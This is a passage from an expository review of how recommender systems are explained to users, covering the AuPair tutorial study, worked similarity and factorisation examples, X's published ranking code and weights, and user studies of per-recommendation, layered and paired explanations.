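Participants took the same test again on day 5, after using AuPair at home. The group that had learned about the engine scored higher on both day 1 (p = .004) and day 5 (p < .001), and the results were nearly identical when Kulesza and colleagues ignored confidence. Neither group's average changed significantly between the tests, so several days of use did not teach people what the 15-minute explanation had.

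Using the system did make the group without the engine explanation more confident. Its members rated their confidence in their own account of the system at 4.5 out of 7 right after the tutorials and 5.25 by day 5, while the other group's rating went from 5.6 to 5.3. The first group had become almost as confident as the second without understanding the system any better, which is a good reason to explain the process early.

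The evidence that understanding led to better music is weaker. Satisfaction with the playlists didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = .129), and comprehension scores on day 5 didn't predict it either (p = .272). But participants whose scores rose most between the two tests were more likely to find that adjusting the station had been worth the effort (p = .041). They also tended to be more satisfied with the playlists, though this link just missed statistical significance (p = .053). Both effects were small, with improvement accounting for 7% and 6% of the variation, respectively. The abstract's claim that these participants were "significantly more likely" to get the recommender to operate to their satisfaction is therefore a little too strong.

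The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, since people who liked their station may have paid more attention to how it worked. Kulesza and colleagues thought it unlikely that making many adjustments had improved people's understanding, because adjustments and improvement were correlated only in the group that knew about the engine (r = .39, against .01 in the other group).

The longer tutorial had no obvious drawback. Participants who received it didn't find the system more demanding, and 22 of the 30 gained confidence in using computers, compared with 16 of the 32 in the other group. People without the engine explanation described AuPair as "confusing" and "overwhelming", while those who had it were more likely to complain that it was "simplistic". But a researcher taught every session in person, and a help page that most people skip would probably achieve less. The study also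 had no group that spent the extra 15 minutes on something else.

### Diagrams and worked calculations

Since few services can offer personal tutorials, designers have tried to put the explanation on the screen. The simplest format is a flow chart of the pipeline, as in the advertising recommender PARIS-ad. For the news service, it would have four boxes: reading history, interest profile, scoring and ranked list. The chart would show a reader the order of the steps and where the service uses her profile, but not the 70% and 30% unless the designer wrote them into the scoring box.

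A layered network, such as the one in SmallWorld, shows the connections between a user and an item. In a social recommender, a line might run from the user to a film she likes, then to a friend who also likes it, and then to another film that friend enjoyed. The user can follow these lines to see which friends have the most influence. This works well for collaborative filtering, which bases its recommendations on such connections, but the lines soon become hard to follow when there are hundreds of friends and films.

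A worked calculation can show something that neither kind of diagram makes visible, which is that two people can get the highest possible similarity score without giving the same ratings. Suppose a reader has rated three articles 5, 3 and 1, and the service looks for people with similar taste. Anna rated the same articles 4, 3 and 2, and Ben rated them 1, 3 and 5. The service first subtracts each person's average, which is 3 for all of them, leaving (2, 0, −2) for the reader, (1, 0, −1) for Anna and (−2, 0, 2) for Ben. The usual measure, Pearson correlation, then takes the dot product of the reader's list and the other person's and divides it by the product of their lengths. Anna gets 4 / (√8 × √2) = 1, the highest possible similarity, and Ben gets −8 / (√8 × √8) = −1, the lowest.

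Few people would guess that Anna counts as a perfect match even though two of her three ratings differ from the reader's. She matches because the service compares which articles people prefer, not how high their ratings are overall.

### Models with readable parts

Diagrams and calculations like these need steps that people can follow, and standard matrix factorisation has only unnamed numbers to offer. One solution is to restrict the numbers so that they have a meaning. Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, used a version that describes each person as a mixture of a few user types. The types are imaginary viewers, each with a rating from 1 to 5 for every film. A person's shares of the types can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the prediction is a weighted average:

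predicted rating = sum of (share of a type × that type's rating)

If someone is 60% "Thrill Seeker" and 40% "Thought Provoker", and these types rate a film 4.5 and 3.0, then the predicted rating is 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 3.9, which anyone who can work out an average can check.

The model learned its types from almost 3.9 million ratings of 100 films. Its typical error on ratings left out of training rose from 0.83 points with three types to 0.85 with five and 0.89 with ten. Manderlier and colleagues chose five and had a language model name and describe each type based on its film ratings. The names distinguish the types less clearly than the ratings do. Both the "Thought Provoker", who likes *Fight Club*, and the "Dark Explorer", who likes *Pulp Fiction*, prefer dark and challenging films.

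In the second part of the study, 326 people each rated three recommended films, most of them with explanations written by a language model. The explanations drew on the user types, on films the person had liked, or on both. People found explanations based on their viewing history slightly more transparent than those based on the user types, although the system doesn't compute its recommendations from that history.

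This result is weak evidence against process explanation, because the explanations from the user types didn't explain the process. The language model was instructed not to mention matrix factorisation or the weights of the types. One participant read that *Jurassic Park* offers a mix of epic action and deeper reflections on human ambition, which describes the film but not how the algorithm works. The participants never saw the readable model itself.

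Large neural recommenders have no such readable types, but researchers can look for readable parts after training. One technique is the sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that translates the recommender's internal numbers into a more legible form. If the recommender represents a user with 64 numbers, the autoencoder might turn them into a list of 2,000, almost all of them zero, and then try to restore the original 64 from this list. Its training minimises two things at once:

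loss = reconstruction error + penalty × total size of the entries

The penalty pushes the network to describe each user with only a few entries, so a single entry is more likely to stand for something recognisable, such as an interest in horror films. Researchers name an entry by looking at the users or films for which it is highest. They can test the name by raising the entry, feeding the restored numbers back into the recommender and checking whether more horror films appear. If more do appear, the researchers have found part of the mechanism and not just a pattern that accompanies it. The names are still human interpretations, and whatever the reconstruction loses stays unexplained.

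### What X has published

A company can go much further and publish its source code. X, formerly Twitter, did so in March 2023 for large parts of its For You feed. The 2023 system collected about 1,500 posts for each request, about half of them from accounts the user followed, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). A trained model then predicted how likely this user was to like each post, reply to it and so on. The system combined the predictions into a score:

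score = sum of (ranking weight × predicted probability) over all actions

The company chooses the ranking weights. The trained model has its own weights, which are numbers it learned from data. Outsiders need both sets of weights to calculate a score.

The 2023 release showed the steps and the form of this sum, and an accompanying file listed some ranking weights, including 13.5 for a reply. But the release left out key parameters, feature sets, the trained model's weights and the data, as NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* points out, so nobody outside the company could calculate an actual post's score.

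People could learn useful things from the code Twitter released. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that clicking "not interested" counted heavily, so users could improve their feed by doing it more often. The code also multiplied the scores of authors who had paid for a blue checkmark, by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. Only the code could show that this was a rule, though users might have suspected it from their feeds.

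Elon Musk, X's owner, promised that outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined how far this was possible with the updated code X published in September 2025. They started from the finished feed and followed each decision back through the code, which has about 615,000 lines. They found 13 dead ends, where code that was in use depended on something X had left out.

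One example is a reply by a paying user, scored for somebody who doesn't follow that user. The code shows that the system drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old. It also shows that the system reduces the score twice, once because the post is a reply and once because the viewer doesn't follow the account. An outsider could calculate that, with the default settings, these reductions cut the score to 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of its original value. But they couldn't calculate the original score, because it came from a model that X hadn't released, and all 30 ranking weights had a default of 0, with the real values set elsewhere.

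The code in use no longer included the bonus for authors who paid. Instead, the model received the author's checkmark status as an input, and Bekavac and Mayer couldn't determine whether this raised or lowered a post's score. X's language model Grok could also give posts labels such as "spam" or "low quality", which the release didn't define.

X published a rewritten system in January 2026, and Musk promised new releases every four weeks, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. It ranks posts with a neural network adapted from Grok. According to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), a version from May let outsiders run the whole prediction pipeline themselves. The most informative release followed on 13 August. It contained the ranking weights used in the live system, together with the code for filtering posts and for training the model. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование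 ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the weights, including these:

| Predicted action | Ranking weight |
| --- | --- |
| Copying the link to share the post | 20 |
| Replying | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Clicking "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

People soon misread the weights to mean that one report cancels out 468 likes (234 / 0.5 = 468). X's developers clarified the next day that the weights apply to the predicted probability that a given viewer will like or report a post, not to the number of likes and reports it has received. On average, a like is more than a thousand times as likely as a report. If the model predicts a 10% chance of a like and a 0.01% chance of a report, the like adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 points and the report subtracts 0.0001 × 234 = 0.0234,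 slightly less than half of what the like added.

Outside researchers can use such figures to study the effects of the company's choices. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* reconstructs the 2023 pipeline to study how false posts spread, and also evaluates the new weights. The reply weight has fallen from 13.5 to 5, so a predicted reply now counts as much as ten predicted likes, down from 27 in 2023.

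The August release still doesn't show everything that determines the order of posts. It includes synthetic data for experiments, but a model trained on it won't have learned what the live model has learned from X's users. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that biases which used to be visible in the code are now hidden in the trained model. It predicts that the model will favour populist and right-wing posts because these attract many reactions. Researchers can't test this prediction with the published code alone. They would need the trained model or an experiment on the live feed.

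Outsiders also can't confirm from the code alone that X runs what it has published. Musk said in July 2026 that X would invite third parties to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The promise matters for accountability because a company could publish fair rules and apply different ones.

### Is the process too complicated to explain?

Most people will never read 615,000 lines of code, and many don't even want a diagram. In 2000, Jonathan Herlocker and co-workers compared 21 ways of explaining film recommendations from collaborative filtering. Chatti and colleagues report that people preferred simple statements about how similar users had rated the film. A full graph of those users, which was closer to how the algorithm worked, scored significantly lower. But the experiment measured how persuasive and satisfying the explanations were, not what people learned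 from them. In the AuPair study, people with no technical training learned the main points in 15 minutes.

Specialists can read the code on everyone else's behalf, but they also make mistakes. The NYU article states that a reply was worth 27 retweets in 2023, but under that year's weights it was worth 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets. The 2025 release also contained old code that no longer ran. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 settings in it that looked like gaps in the release until they checked whether anything still used them. They suggest that companies mark or remove such code.

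Reading code on this scale is becoming easier. Bekavac and Mayer had Anthropic's Claude models locate definitions and trace references across files, then verified the results themselves. Keeping an explanation up to date may be harder than writing it, because platforms change their weights often. Musk said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours.

### Gaming and trade secrets

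Anyone who knows the rules can exploit them. Two weeks after the August release, *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) explained to musicians how native video, "reply loops" and link penalties affect their promotion. The *x-algo* project turned the May release into a toolkit for writing posts the algorithm will favour. If many people use such tools, the feed could fill with posts designed to provoke replies.

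The risk that people will game an algorithm once it is explained depends on what the company reveals. Some rules keep working when everybody knows them. Antipov explains, for example, that X counts a negative reaction in its ranking only if the post appeared in the person's home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post en masse should therefore have less effect, whether or not its members have read the code. But spammers who know a spam filter's exact threshold can stay just below it. Companies have a good reason to keep such thresholds secret, but a much weaker one to hide whether a reply counts more than a like.

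Companies also treat their ranking methods as trade secrets. X's own release weakens this argument for ranking weights, since a competitor that copied them would still lack X's users and their data. In *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) accept that some secrets are legitimate but suspect that much of the resistance comes from a wish to avoid embarrassment. They propose outside audits as an alternative. Auditors could inspect the code, settings and user data in confidence and report whether the system does what the company claims. Audits would make companies more accountable, but they would help ordinary users predict or steer their feeds only if the auditors also published a readable account of the rules.

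### From the general rule to one person's feed

Even a complete and honest account of the algorithm may not explain why a user sees what she sees. Stray and colleagues point out that a high weight for a type of content doesn't mean a user will see much of it, because that also depends on how much of it other people post. They conclude that ranking code explains little without data on how people behave.

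X tried to close this gap with a tool called Under the Hood, introduced with the August release. People who have posted at least ten times in the past month can use it to download a file about their own account (Slashdot, *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*). The file shows whether X has attached any labels to their account or posts that could limit who sees them. In September, X also began notifying users when local laws had reduced a post's visibility (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*). The tool adds information missing from the code, which lists the possible labels but doesn't show whether X has applied one to a particular author. But it reports totals for a whole month and is meant for people who write posts, so it doesn't show a reader why a particular post is at the top of her feed.

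## The case for explaining each recommendation

Most people see a recommendation when they are deciding something, such as whether to open an article or which film to watch. They may have only a few seconds, and showing them their profile or a scoring formula won't help much in that time. A one-line explanation such as "Because you like privacy" gives someone looking for something to read a reason to open this article, without making her learn how the news service works.

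People's stated preferences support explaining each recommendation. In *Post-hoc Explanations for Complex Model Recommendations using Simple Methods*, Shmaryahu, Shani and Shapira asked 207 people, most of them engineering students, what they wanted from an explanation of a film recommendation. They most wanted it to be easy to understand, but also accurate, convincing and short. The only property they didn't consider important was a full account of the mechanism. About half of them had taken a course in machine learning, so a lack of technical background is unlikely to be the reason. But none of the explanations in the study described the real mechanism, so participants were judging a kind of explanation they hadn't been shown.

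In the same experiment, people rarely made the effort to open an explanation. One group had to click a button below each film to see one, and did so for 24% of the recommendations. Another group saw the first few words and clicked to read the rest for 14%. Some participants said they hadn't noticed the option, or hadn't needed an explanation to judge the film. If designers want people to read an output explanation, they have to put all of it next to the item, where there is only room for a line or two.

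### How designers find a reason

A user's opinion of a film she hasn't seen is unknown. As Vig (2010) points out in *Intelligent Tagging Interfaces*, explanations therefore link her to the film through something in between, which can be other users, films she has already rated, or features such as genre. Designers can find this link in several ways, which differ in how much they draw on the recommender.

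| Method | Example | What it uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbours | "85% of people with your taste liked this" | Other users' ratings and a measure of similarity between users |
| Similar item | "People who like *Rear Window* also like this" | The user's history and a measure of similarity between items |
| Matched feature | "Directed by Alfred Hitchcock" | The item's features and the user's history |
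| Borrowed reason | Any of the above | Only the recommender's choice of item, plus a second, simpler recommender |
| Feature attribution | "0.56 points for your interest in privacy" | The recommender's score and what contributed to it |
| Counterfactual | "You would not have seen this if…" | The recommender's results for changed inputs |
| Language model | Free text | Whatever the designer puts in the prompt |

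If a service recommends films by comparing neighbours, a neighbour explanation describes what it really does. But designers also use such explanations for other systems. In *User Perception of Recommendation Explanation* (2023), every recommendation came from matrix factorisation. The researchers used the model's numbers for each user to find the 100 users most similar to each participant, and then calculated:

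share = neighbours who liked the film / neighbours who watched it

If 40 of the 100 neighbours have watched a film and 34 of them liked it, the share is 85%. If only two have watched it and both liked it, the share is 100%. That is much weaker evidence, but it looks better to the user, who sees only the percentage.

For a similar-item explanation, the researchers searched the films the participant had liked for the one whose numbers were closest to the recommended film's. Shmaryahu and colleagues used a simpler measure, the number of people who watched both films divided by the number who watched at least one. If 300 people watched both and 1,200 watched at least one, the similarity is 0.25.

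Matched features pose a different problem, because almost any film has something in common with a person's history. The 2023 study picked the feature whose share of the person's history differed most from its share of all films. With *u* for the first share and *g* for the second, the measure is:

difference = u × log(u / g) + (1 − u) × log((1 − u) / (1 − g))

Suppose dramas make up 60% of a person's films and 50% of all films, while Hitchcock directed 20% of her films and 1% of all films. With natural logarithms, drama scores 0.02 and Hitchcock 0.43, so the explanation names Hitchcock. However, the formula also gives high scores to features a person avoids. If comedies make up 5% of her films and 35% of all films, comedy scores 0.26, well above drama. The formula can also choose dull features. For one participant, it explained *North by Northwest* by the fact that the film was from the USA,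 whereas a human helper picked its director.

Shmaryahu and colleagues explained recommendations without needing access to the recommender's internals. Two complex models chose the films, one based on matrix factorisation and the other on a neural network. Six simple recommenders then scored each choice, and any that scored it highly enough could supply the explanation, for example that the film shares an actor with one the user liked. Leaving popularity aside, at least one simple recommender could explain 65% of the recommended films. If none could, participants read only that the system predicted a good match.

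A complex model and a simple method can recommend the same film for different reasons. The complex models had learned only from people's ratings, so they couldn't have chosen a film for its actors. But participants gave their lowest ratings to films that none of the simple methods supported, even though they saw no explanations for any of the films in this comparison. An explanation taken from a simple method can therefore be a sign that a recommendation is good, even if it isn't why the complex model made it.

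Feature attribution stays closer to the computation. In the news example, it only has to report the two terms of B's score. A neural network doesn't simply add up its inputs, so a program has to estimate their contributions, for instance by deleting one article from the reading history and measuring how far the score falls. This estimate can be misleading when two inputs are redundant. If the reader has opened two nearly identical articles about privacy, deleting either one may not change the score, and both will seem irrelevant. Such calculations also take a lot of computing power, which is one reason Shmaryahu and colleagues preferred simple methods.

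A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have led to a different result. Chatti and colleagues define it as the minimal set of changes needed to flip a model's output. In the news example, any one of these changes would put A above B:

- The reader's interest in recommender systems rises from 0.6 to more than 0.775.
- Her interest in privacy falls from 0.8 to less than 0.45.
- B's popularity falls from 0.9 to less than about 0.57.

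The first change is the smallest, so the explanation would read "B would not be first if you were a little more interested in recommender systems." This is true and useful to a reader who would rather see A at the top. But B isn't about recommender systems, and the explanation leaves out both things that gave B its points. The smallest change is not always the best explanation, so designers also have to decide which kinds of change to consider.

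A language model can turn any of these reasons into fluent text, or write a plausible reason without them.

### From neighbour charts to tag clouds

Much of the appeal of output explanation comes from early experiments. Simple summaries of the neighbours' ratings did best in the comparison by Herlocker and co-workers, but that study did not establish whether these summaries also helped people choose well.

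Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney tested this in 2005, in a small study of book recommendations. They compared a chart of the neighbours' ratings with a list of keywords that matched the user's profile and a list of the books she had rated that most influenced the recommendation. Participants rated each book on the basis of the explanation alone, and again after learning more about it. This gives a simple measure:

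error = rating from the explanation − rating after learning more

A positive error means that the explanation led people to overrate the book. The neighbour charts had this effect, while the keyword and influence explanations led to more accurate estimates. A likely reason is that the system recommends books based on the neighbours' ratings, so the neighbours have usually enjoyed them. Almost every chart therefore looks good and can't help people tell a good recommendation from a poor one, whereas keywords vary more from book to book.

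*Tagsplanations* (Vig, Sen and Riedl, 2009) also found that features worked well in explanations, even though the recommender didn't use them. The features were tags from the film site MovieLens, such as "quirky". Each tag had a preference value, based on the user's ratings of films with that tag, and a relevance value, based on a correlation across many users. If people who like action films tend to rate *Die Hard* highly, then "action" is highly relevant to *Die Hard*. The site based its recommendations on ratings, not tags, but the explanations were still partly connected to the recommendations because both tag values also drew on ratings.

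Participants tried four versions of the display. Two showed both relevance and preference, one sorting the tags by relevance and the other by preference. The third showed only relevance, and the fourth only preference. Vig reports that over 80% of participants agreed that the best version helped them understand why the site had recommended a film, decide whether they would like it, and judge whether it suited their mood. Over 80% also called the explanations good for films they had already seen, and participants preferred subjective tags such as "funny" to factual ones. These results show how useful people found the tags, but the experiment, unlike Bilgic and Mooney's, didn't check whether people then made better choices.

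In 2014, Fatih Gedikli and co-workers compared ten types of explanation and measured separately how well each served several aims. Some were familiar charts, and two were new displays based on tag clouds, in which words vary in size or style. The tag clouds based on film content were particularly good at making the system seem transparent and at satisfying users, although they took more mental effort to read. This is some evidence against making every explanation as short as possible, since people seem willing to work a little harder if they learn something about the film.

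The 2023 study allows a finer comparison because it had 39 people, most of them students, rate 2,536 explanations. Sixteen other participants, called peers, wrote some of these explanations, and the rest were automatic. A peer looked at 15 films a user had rated and reviewed, then wrote what they would say to recommend a particular film to that user. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

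| Explanation | "I understand why this movie is recommended" | Convincing | Satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text by a peer | 3.59 | 3.70 | 3.79 |
| Neighbours | 3.60 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| Matched feature | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.31 |
| Popularity | 3.23 | 3.22 | 3.24 |
| Similar film | 3.24 | 3.34 | 3.18 |
| Random feature | 2.80 | 2.81 | 2.95 |

The peers did not help choose the films and had no access to the algorithm, but people said they understood the recommendation as well from a peer's text as from the best automatic explanation. This column therefore measures only perceived transparency. The result also suggests that a language model's text could easily satisfy people, since a model given only a user's history and a description of the film is in much the same position as the peers.

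Participants also wrote down their own reasons for wanting or not wanting to watch each film. They were more satisfied with explanations that named the same aspects, such as the director or the genre. Those aspects may not be the system's reasons for recommending the film.

A poor explanation can be worse than none. Reading a random feature, or one chosen without regard to the person's history, made participants less interested in a film than its title and poster had. However, the experiments don't agree on a single best type. Of the 93 people who told Shmaryahu and colleagues which explanation they had liked best, 52% described one based on features and 33% one based on other people's choices. In the 2023 study, the neighbour explanation did better than the one based on a matched feature. Wording may explain the difference, since one study's feature explanation named a single feature, sometimes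 an uninteresting one, while the other's could list a shared actor, director and genre. Participants in the Shmaryahu study also gave lower ratings to the longest type, which listed everything a film shared with the user's whole profile.

### "Why am I seeing this?" on six platforms

Large platforms have also adopted output explanations, but often put them where people won't see them. In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) went through the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn and recorded 210 "cues", which are notices, labels and controls that refer to the platform's algorithms. More than half (114) concerned recommendations or ranking, 67 concerned advertising, and 29 concerned content moderation. The cues include settings pages and documentation as well as the "why am I seeing this" notices that open from a post or an advertisement.

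| Property | Share of all 210 cues |
| --- | --- |
| Discloses a source or status, for example that a post is sponsored | 46% |
| Gives a reason | 41% |
| Describes the mechanism | 13% |
| Links to a history, log or public record | 14% |
| Lets people hide an item or see less of its kind | 29% |
| Lets people change their preferences | 11% |
| Offers no direct action | 55% |
| States how far or how long an action applies | 9% |

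Only 9% of the cues about recommendations were visible next to the recommended item, compared with 36% of those about advertising. Another 58% were in a menu or information panel, and the rest were in settings or on separate pages. The typical cue was two steps away. Participants in the film study rarely clicked even once, so most people probably don't read these notices while deciding what to watch or read. The case for output explanation depends on the reason being available at that moment, so the platforms lose much of its benefit.

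Users can check very little of what they do find. Of the cues about recommendations, 86% helped people understand what was going on, but only 7% linked to any record, such as the user's activity history, and only 2% offered a way to contest a decision. The controls are also often vague. Someone who taps "see less" usually can't find out whether this affects one account, a whole topic or only the next few days.

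These percentages count each cue once, however often people see it, so they describe what the apps contain, not what a typical user sees. Guo and Wei also didn't test whether the reasons were true, as researchers have done for advertising explanations.

### Persuading people or helping them decide

A service that earns money when people click has a motive to choose persuasive explanations, and the usual way of testing explanations on a live service can reinforce it. The 2023 study calls online experiments "a gold criterion" for recommender systems and gives the click-through rate as an example of what they measure. But a higher click-through rate shows only that more people opened the item, and they may have regretted it.

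Asking users doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to prefer explanations that only praise the item. In *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, Ahmad, Hellgren and Said (2025) showed 129 people explanations of popular films that mentioned either only good points or both good and bad ones. The purely positive ones scored consistently higher on perceived trust, transparency, effectiveness and satisfaction. But a viewer who dislikes slow films would make a better decision if the explanation mentioned that a film was slow. So users' impression that an explanation helped them decide is weak evidence that it did.

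Supporters of output explanation can reply that this is a problem with particular explanations and tests, not with explaining single items. An explanation can be both persuasive and effective, since someone who becomes keener on a film that suits her has also judged it more accurately. In the 2023 study, a peer's text raised people's average wish to watch a film from 3.24 to 3.70 out of 5 and brought their expectations closer to what they thought after reading the full details. The two aims conflict when an item doesn't suit the user, because a persuasive explanation then makes her estimate less accurate.

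Researchers can measure this separately with the before-and-after ratings that Bilgic and Mooney used. They should report the average size of the errors as well as the average error, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Someone who expects to give one film a 5 and another a 1, and then gives both a 3, has an average error of zero but was wrong by two points each time. The test also has to include items that people will dislike, for instance by choosing some at random. Otherwise, an explanation that praises everything will look accurate because the recommendations are good.

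Researchers face a related difficulty in measuring persuasion. In the experiment by Shmaryahu and colleagues, films with certain explanations got higher ratings than films without them, but those films were also more popular with people who hadn't read the explanations. To separate the effect of the explanation from the quality of the film, an experiment has to show some people the film with the explanation and others the same film without it.

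Bilgic and Mooney argued that effectiveness matters more than persuasion in the long run, even for the company, because users come to trust a system that helps them choose well. To act on this, a company has to measure more than clicks.

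## The case for combining scopes and letting people ask

A reader who is choosing an article may only want to know why the news service recommends it. After a week of nothing but privacy articles, she will probably want to see what the service believes about her. If she also writes for the site and few people see her work, she will want to know how the ranking treats new articles. Each question calls for a different scope, so some researchers argue that designers should find out what people ask, prepare answers about the input, the algorithm and the output, and let people choose, rather than pick a single scope in advance.

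### Which scope answers which question

Brian Lim and Anind Dey sorted the questions people ask about apps that adapt to their surroundings into "intelligibility types". They built eight types into Laksa, a prototype phone app that shows friends and colleagues whether someone is free to talk (*Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application*, 2011). The table applies these types to the news service.

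| Type | In the news example | Scope of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What | "What is my interest in robotics?" | Input |
| Inputs | "What information about me went into this list?" | Input |
| Outputs | "Which other articles could have come first?" | Output |
| Why | "Why is B first?" | Output |
| Why not | "Why isn't A first?" | Output |
| How to | "When does an article come first?" | Process |
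| What if | "What if I were more interested in robotics?" | Input and output |
| Certainty | "How sure are you that I like privacy?" | Input |

Some types of explanation can fall under more than one scope. "How sure are you that I'll like B?" is about certainty, but it also concerns a result. The Laksa app infers a user's place from wireless signals, which makes the place a result, but it also uses the place as an input to work out whether she is available.

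Questions with the same scope can need different answers. The service can explain why B is first by listing B's points, without mentioning A. To explain why A isn't first, it has to compare the two and show that A leads by 0.112 points on the reader's interests, but B leads by 0.21 on popularity.

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, extended this approach to AI products in general. They compiled a bank of typical questions that users might ask, based on what existing explanation algorithms can answer. They then used it in interviews with 20 design practitioners to identify what products need that the algorithms don't provide.

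Most categories in the bank resemble Lim and Dey's, but some are new. One is how much could change without affecting the result, which concerns the output. Another is how often the system makes mistakes, which concerns the process because it is about the system's general behaviour. The bank also includes questions about what data the system learned from. None of the three scopes fully covers these, since most training data is about other people.

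A year later, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) made users' questions the starting point for the whole design. A guide matches each kind of question to suitable explanation techniques, and the design team evaluates the finished design against the same questions. Liao and colleagues demonstrated the process on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

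### Tracing a mistake through the system

The Laksa study shows why one person may need several scopes within a few minutes. Laksa is an app that infers a user's place, movement and surrounding sounds from their phone, then applies rules such as "in the office and talking means unavailable". Twelve people tried it in staged situations around a university campus, with prerecorded sensor data.

In one situation, participants were looking for a book in the library when their phones rang loudly. A coworker had called because Laksa showed them as available. One participant asked what would happen if her place were the library and her ringer silent. Laksa answered "semi-available", so the rules worked and the app had probably sensed something incorrectly. Others looked at the inputs and quickly saw that Laksa had placed them in a nearby office. They could then ask why it hadn't chosen the library,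 and a map showed that their estimated position didn't overlap with it.

One participant's only question was when she would be semi-available. She saw "library" among the conditions and thought this meant Laksa knew where she was. The rule was accurate, but she couldn't tell that the app had failed to apply it because she hadn't seen her current inputs.

People's questions also depended on the situation. They tried all kinds of questions when exploring the app, but mostly looked at the inputs when they wanted to know what a friend was doing. When they suspected a mistake, they asked "why", "why not" and "how to" questions. This supports the view that no single scope is enough, although the researchers had set the tasks and encouraged participants to investigate.

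### Explanations in layers

Showing every answer at once would fill the screen, so designers often show a short version first and the rest on request, which is called progressive disclosure. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends this for people who are tired or in a hurry. Users in that study often read only the first sentence of a long text, and experts complained about explanations with "30 plots slapped down".

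Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Explanation with Varying Level of Details*, redesigned RIMA along these lines. The new version recommends scientific papers and answers four questions:

- "What" shows the user's five strongest interests at the top of the page.
- "Why" gives each paper a similarity score and uses colours to link its keywords to these interests. A button opens a chart with the similarity of each keyword to each interest.
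- "What if" lets users change their interests and see which papers RIMA would still recommend.
- "How" opens a flow chart of the algorithm, which users can expand to follow their own data through each step.

The interests and short reasons are always visible, and everything else is behind a button. Five people who tested early designs asked for this arrangement.

Fourteen students and researchers then tried the finished version at three levels. The basic level left out the keyword chart and the flow chart, the intermediate level left out only the flow chart, and the advanced level had everything. Eight participants found the intermediate level most useful for judging whether a paper was relevant, and four chose the advanced level. When asked which level made the system most transparent, eight chose the advanced level and four the intermediate one. People preferred different explanations for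 different purposes, which fits the argument for combining scopes, and all 14 wanted to keep the option of choosing between levels.

The study doesn't show that the choice improved anyone's understanding, since it had no test of understanding and no comparison group. The three levels also differ in both detail and scope. The keyword chart gives more detail about an output, whereas the flow chart explains a new part of the system. The advanced level may have seemed more transparent because it covered the process, not because it was longer.

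In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) tested the amount of detail separately from the way people reach it. They gave 32 people either summaries or detailed explanations of the data behind AI systems, with and without progressive disclosure. People trusted the systems more, considered them fairer and felt they understood them better after reading the detailed explanations. They also preferred the detailed explanations, even though reading them took more mental effort. Progressive disclosure made people feel that they had learned more, but it didn't effectively reduce the effort.

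That weakens the usual argument for layers, at least for explanations of this kind. Even the detailed versions took only moderate effort, rated 3.5 on a seven-point scale, so there may have been little overload to relieve. The benefits were also mostly a matter of perception. In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt warn that detail may have made people overconfident, because some read only parts of the explanation. They tried to measure understanding by asking participants to criticise the systems, but the answers were hard to mark because people could draw different but equally defensible conclusions from the same information.

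### Pairing explanations to prevent misreadings

People can also mistake a correct explanation for the answer to a question it doesn't address. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that each prevents a likely misreading of the other.

Their example is a system that predicts heart attacks. A feature attribution might show that cholesterol contributes most to a patient's risk, and the patient may wrongly conclude that lowering his cholesterol is enough. A counterfactual might show that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would change the prediction, which on its own could suggest that these two factors matter most. Together, the two explanations show that the biggest contributor to his risk differs from the easiest way to reduce it.

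A good second explanation adds something new, may be more general or more specific than the first, and repeats little of it. But the two need some common ground, or people won't be able to connect them. Xuan and colleagues express part of this as a formula:

information gain = information in the second explanation − information it shares with the first

If we count facts, a second explanation with six facts, two of which are already in the first, adds four. The paper suggests measures such as the length of an explanation or its number of features, but doesn't choose a unit. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing candidate pairs of explanations than for calculating an exact value.

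The 2025 paper didn't test the pairs on users, but Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) did in *Explanation Navigator*, using a system that scores applications for a higher credit limit. They first interviewed nine people about three explanations of one applicant's score: a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change with each feature. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important. All nine tried to read importance from the shape of the curves, which doesn't show it.

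Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these mistakes. People tended to stick with the explanation they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered each question with the right explanation didn't solve the problem either, because it never told people why the first explanation couldn't answer their question.

The researchers therefore built a chatbot that first states what the current explanation can't show and then presents one that can. In an online experiment, 316 people saw either feature attributions or curves, with one of three kinds of help. They then answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The table shows how often they recognised that their explanation couldn't answer a question.

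| Help | Feature attribution | Curves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A short note on what the explanation shows | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
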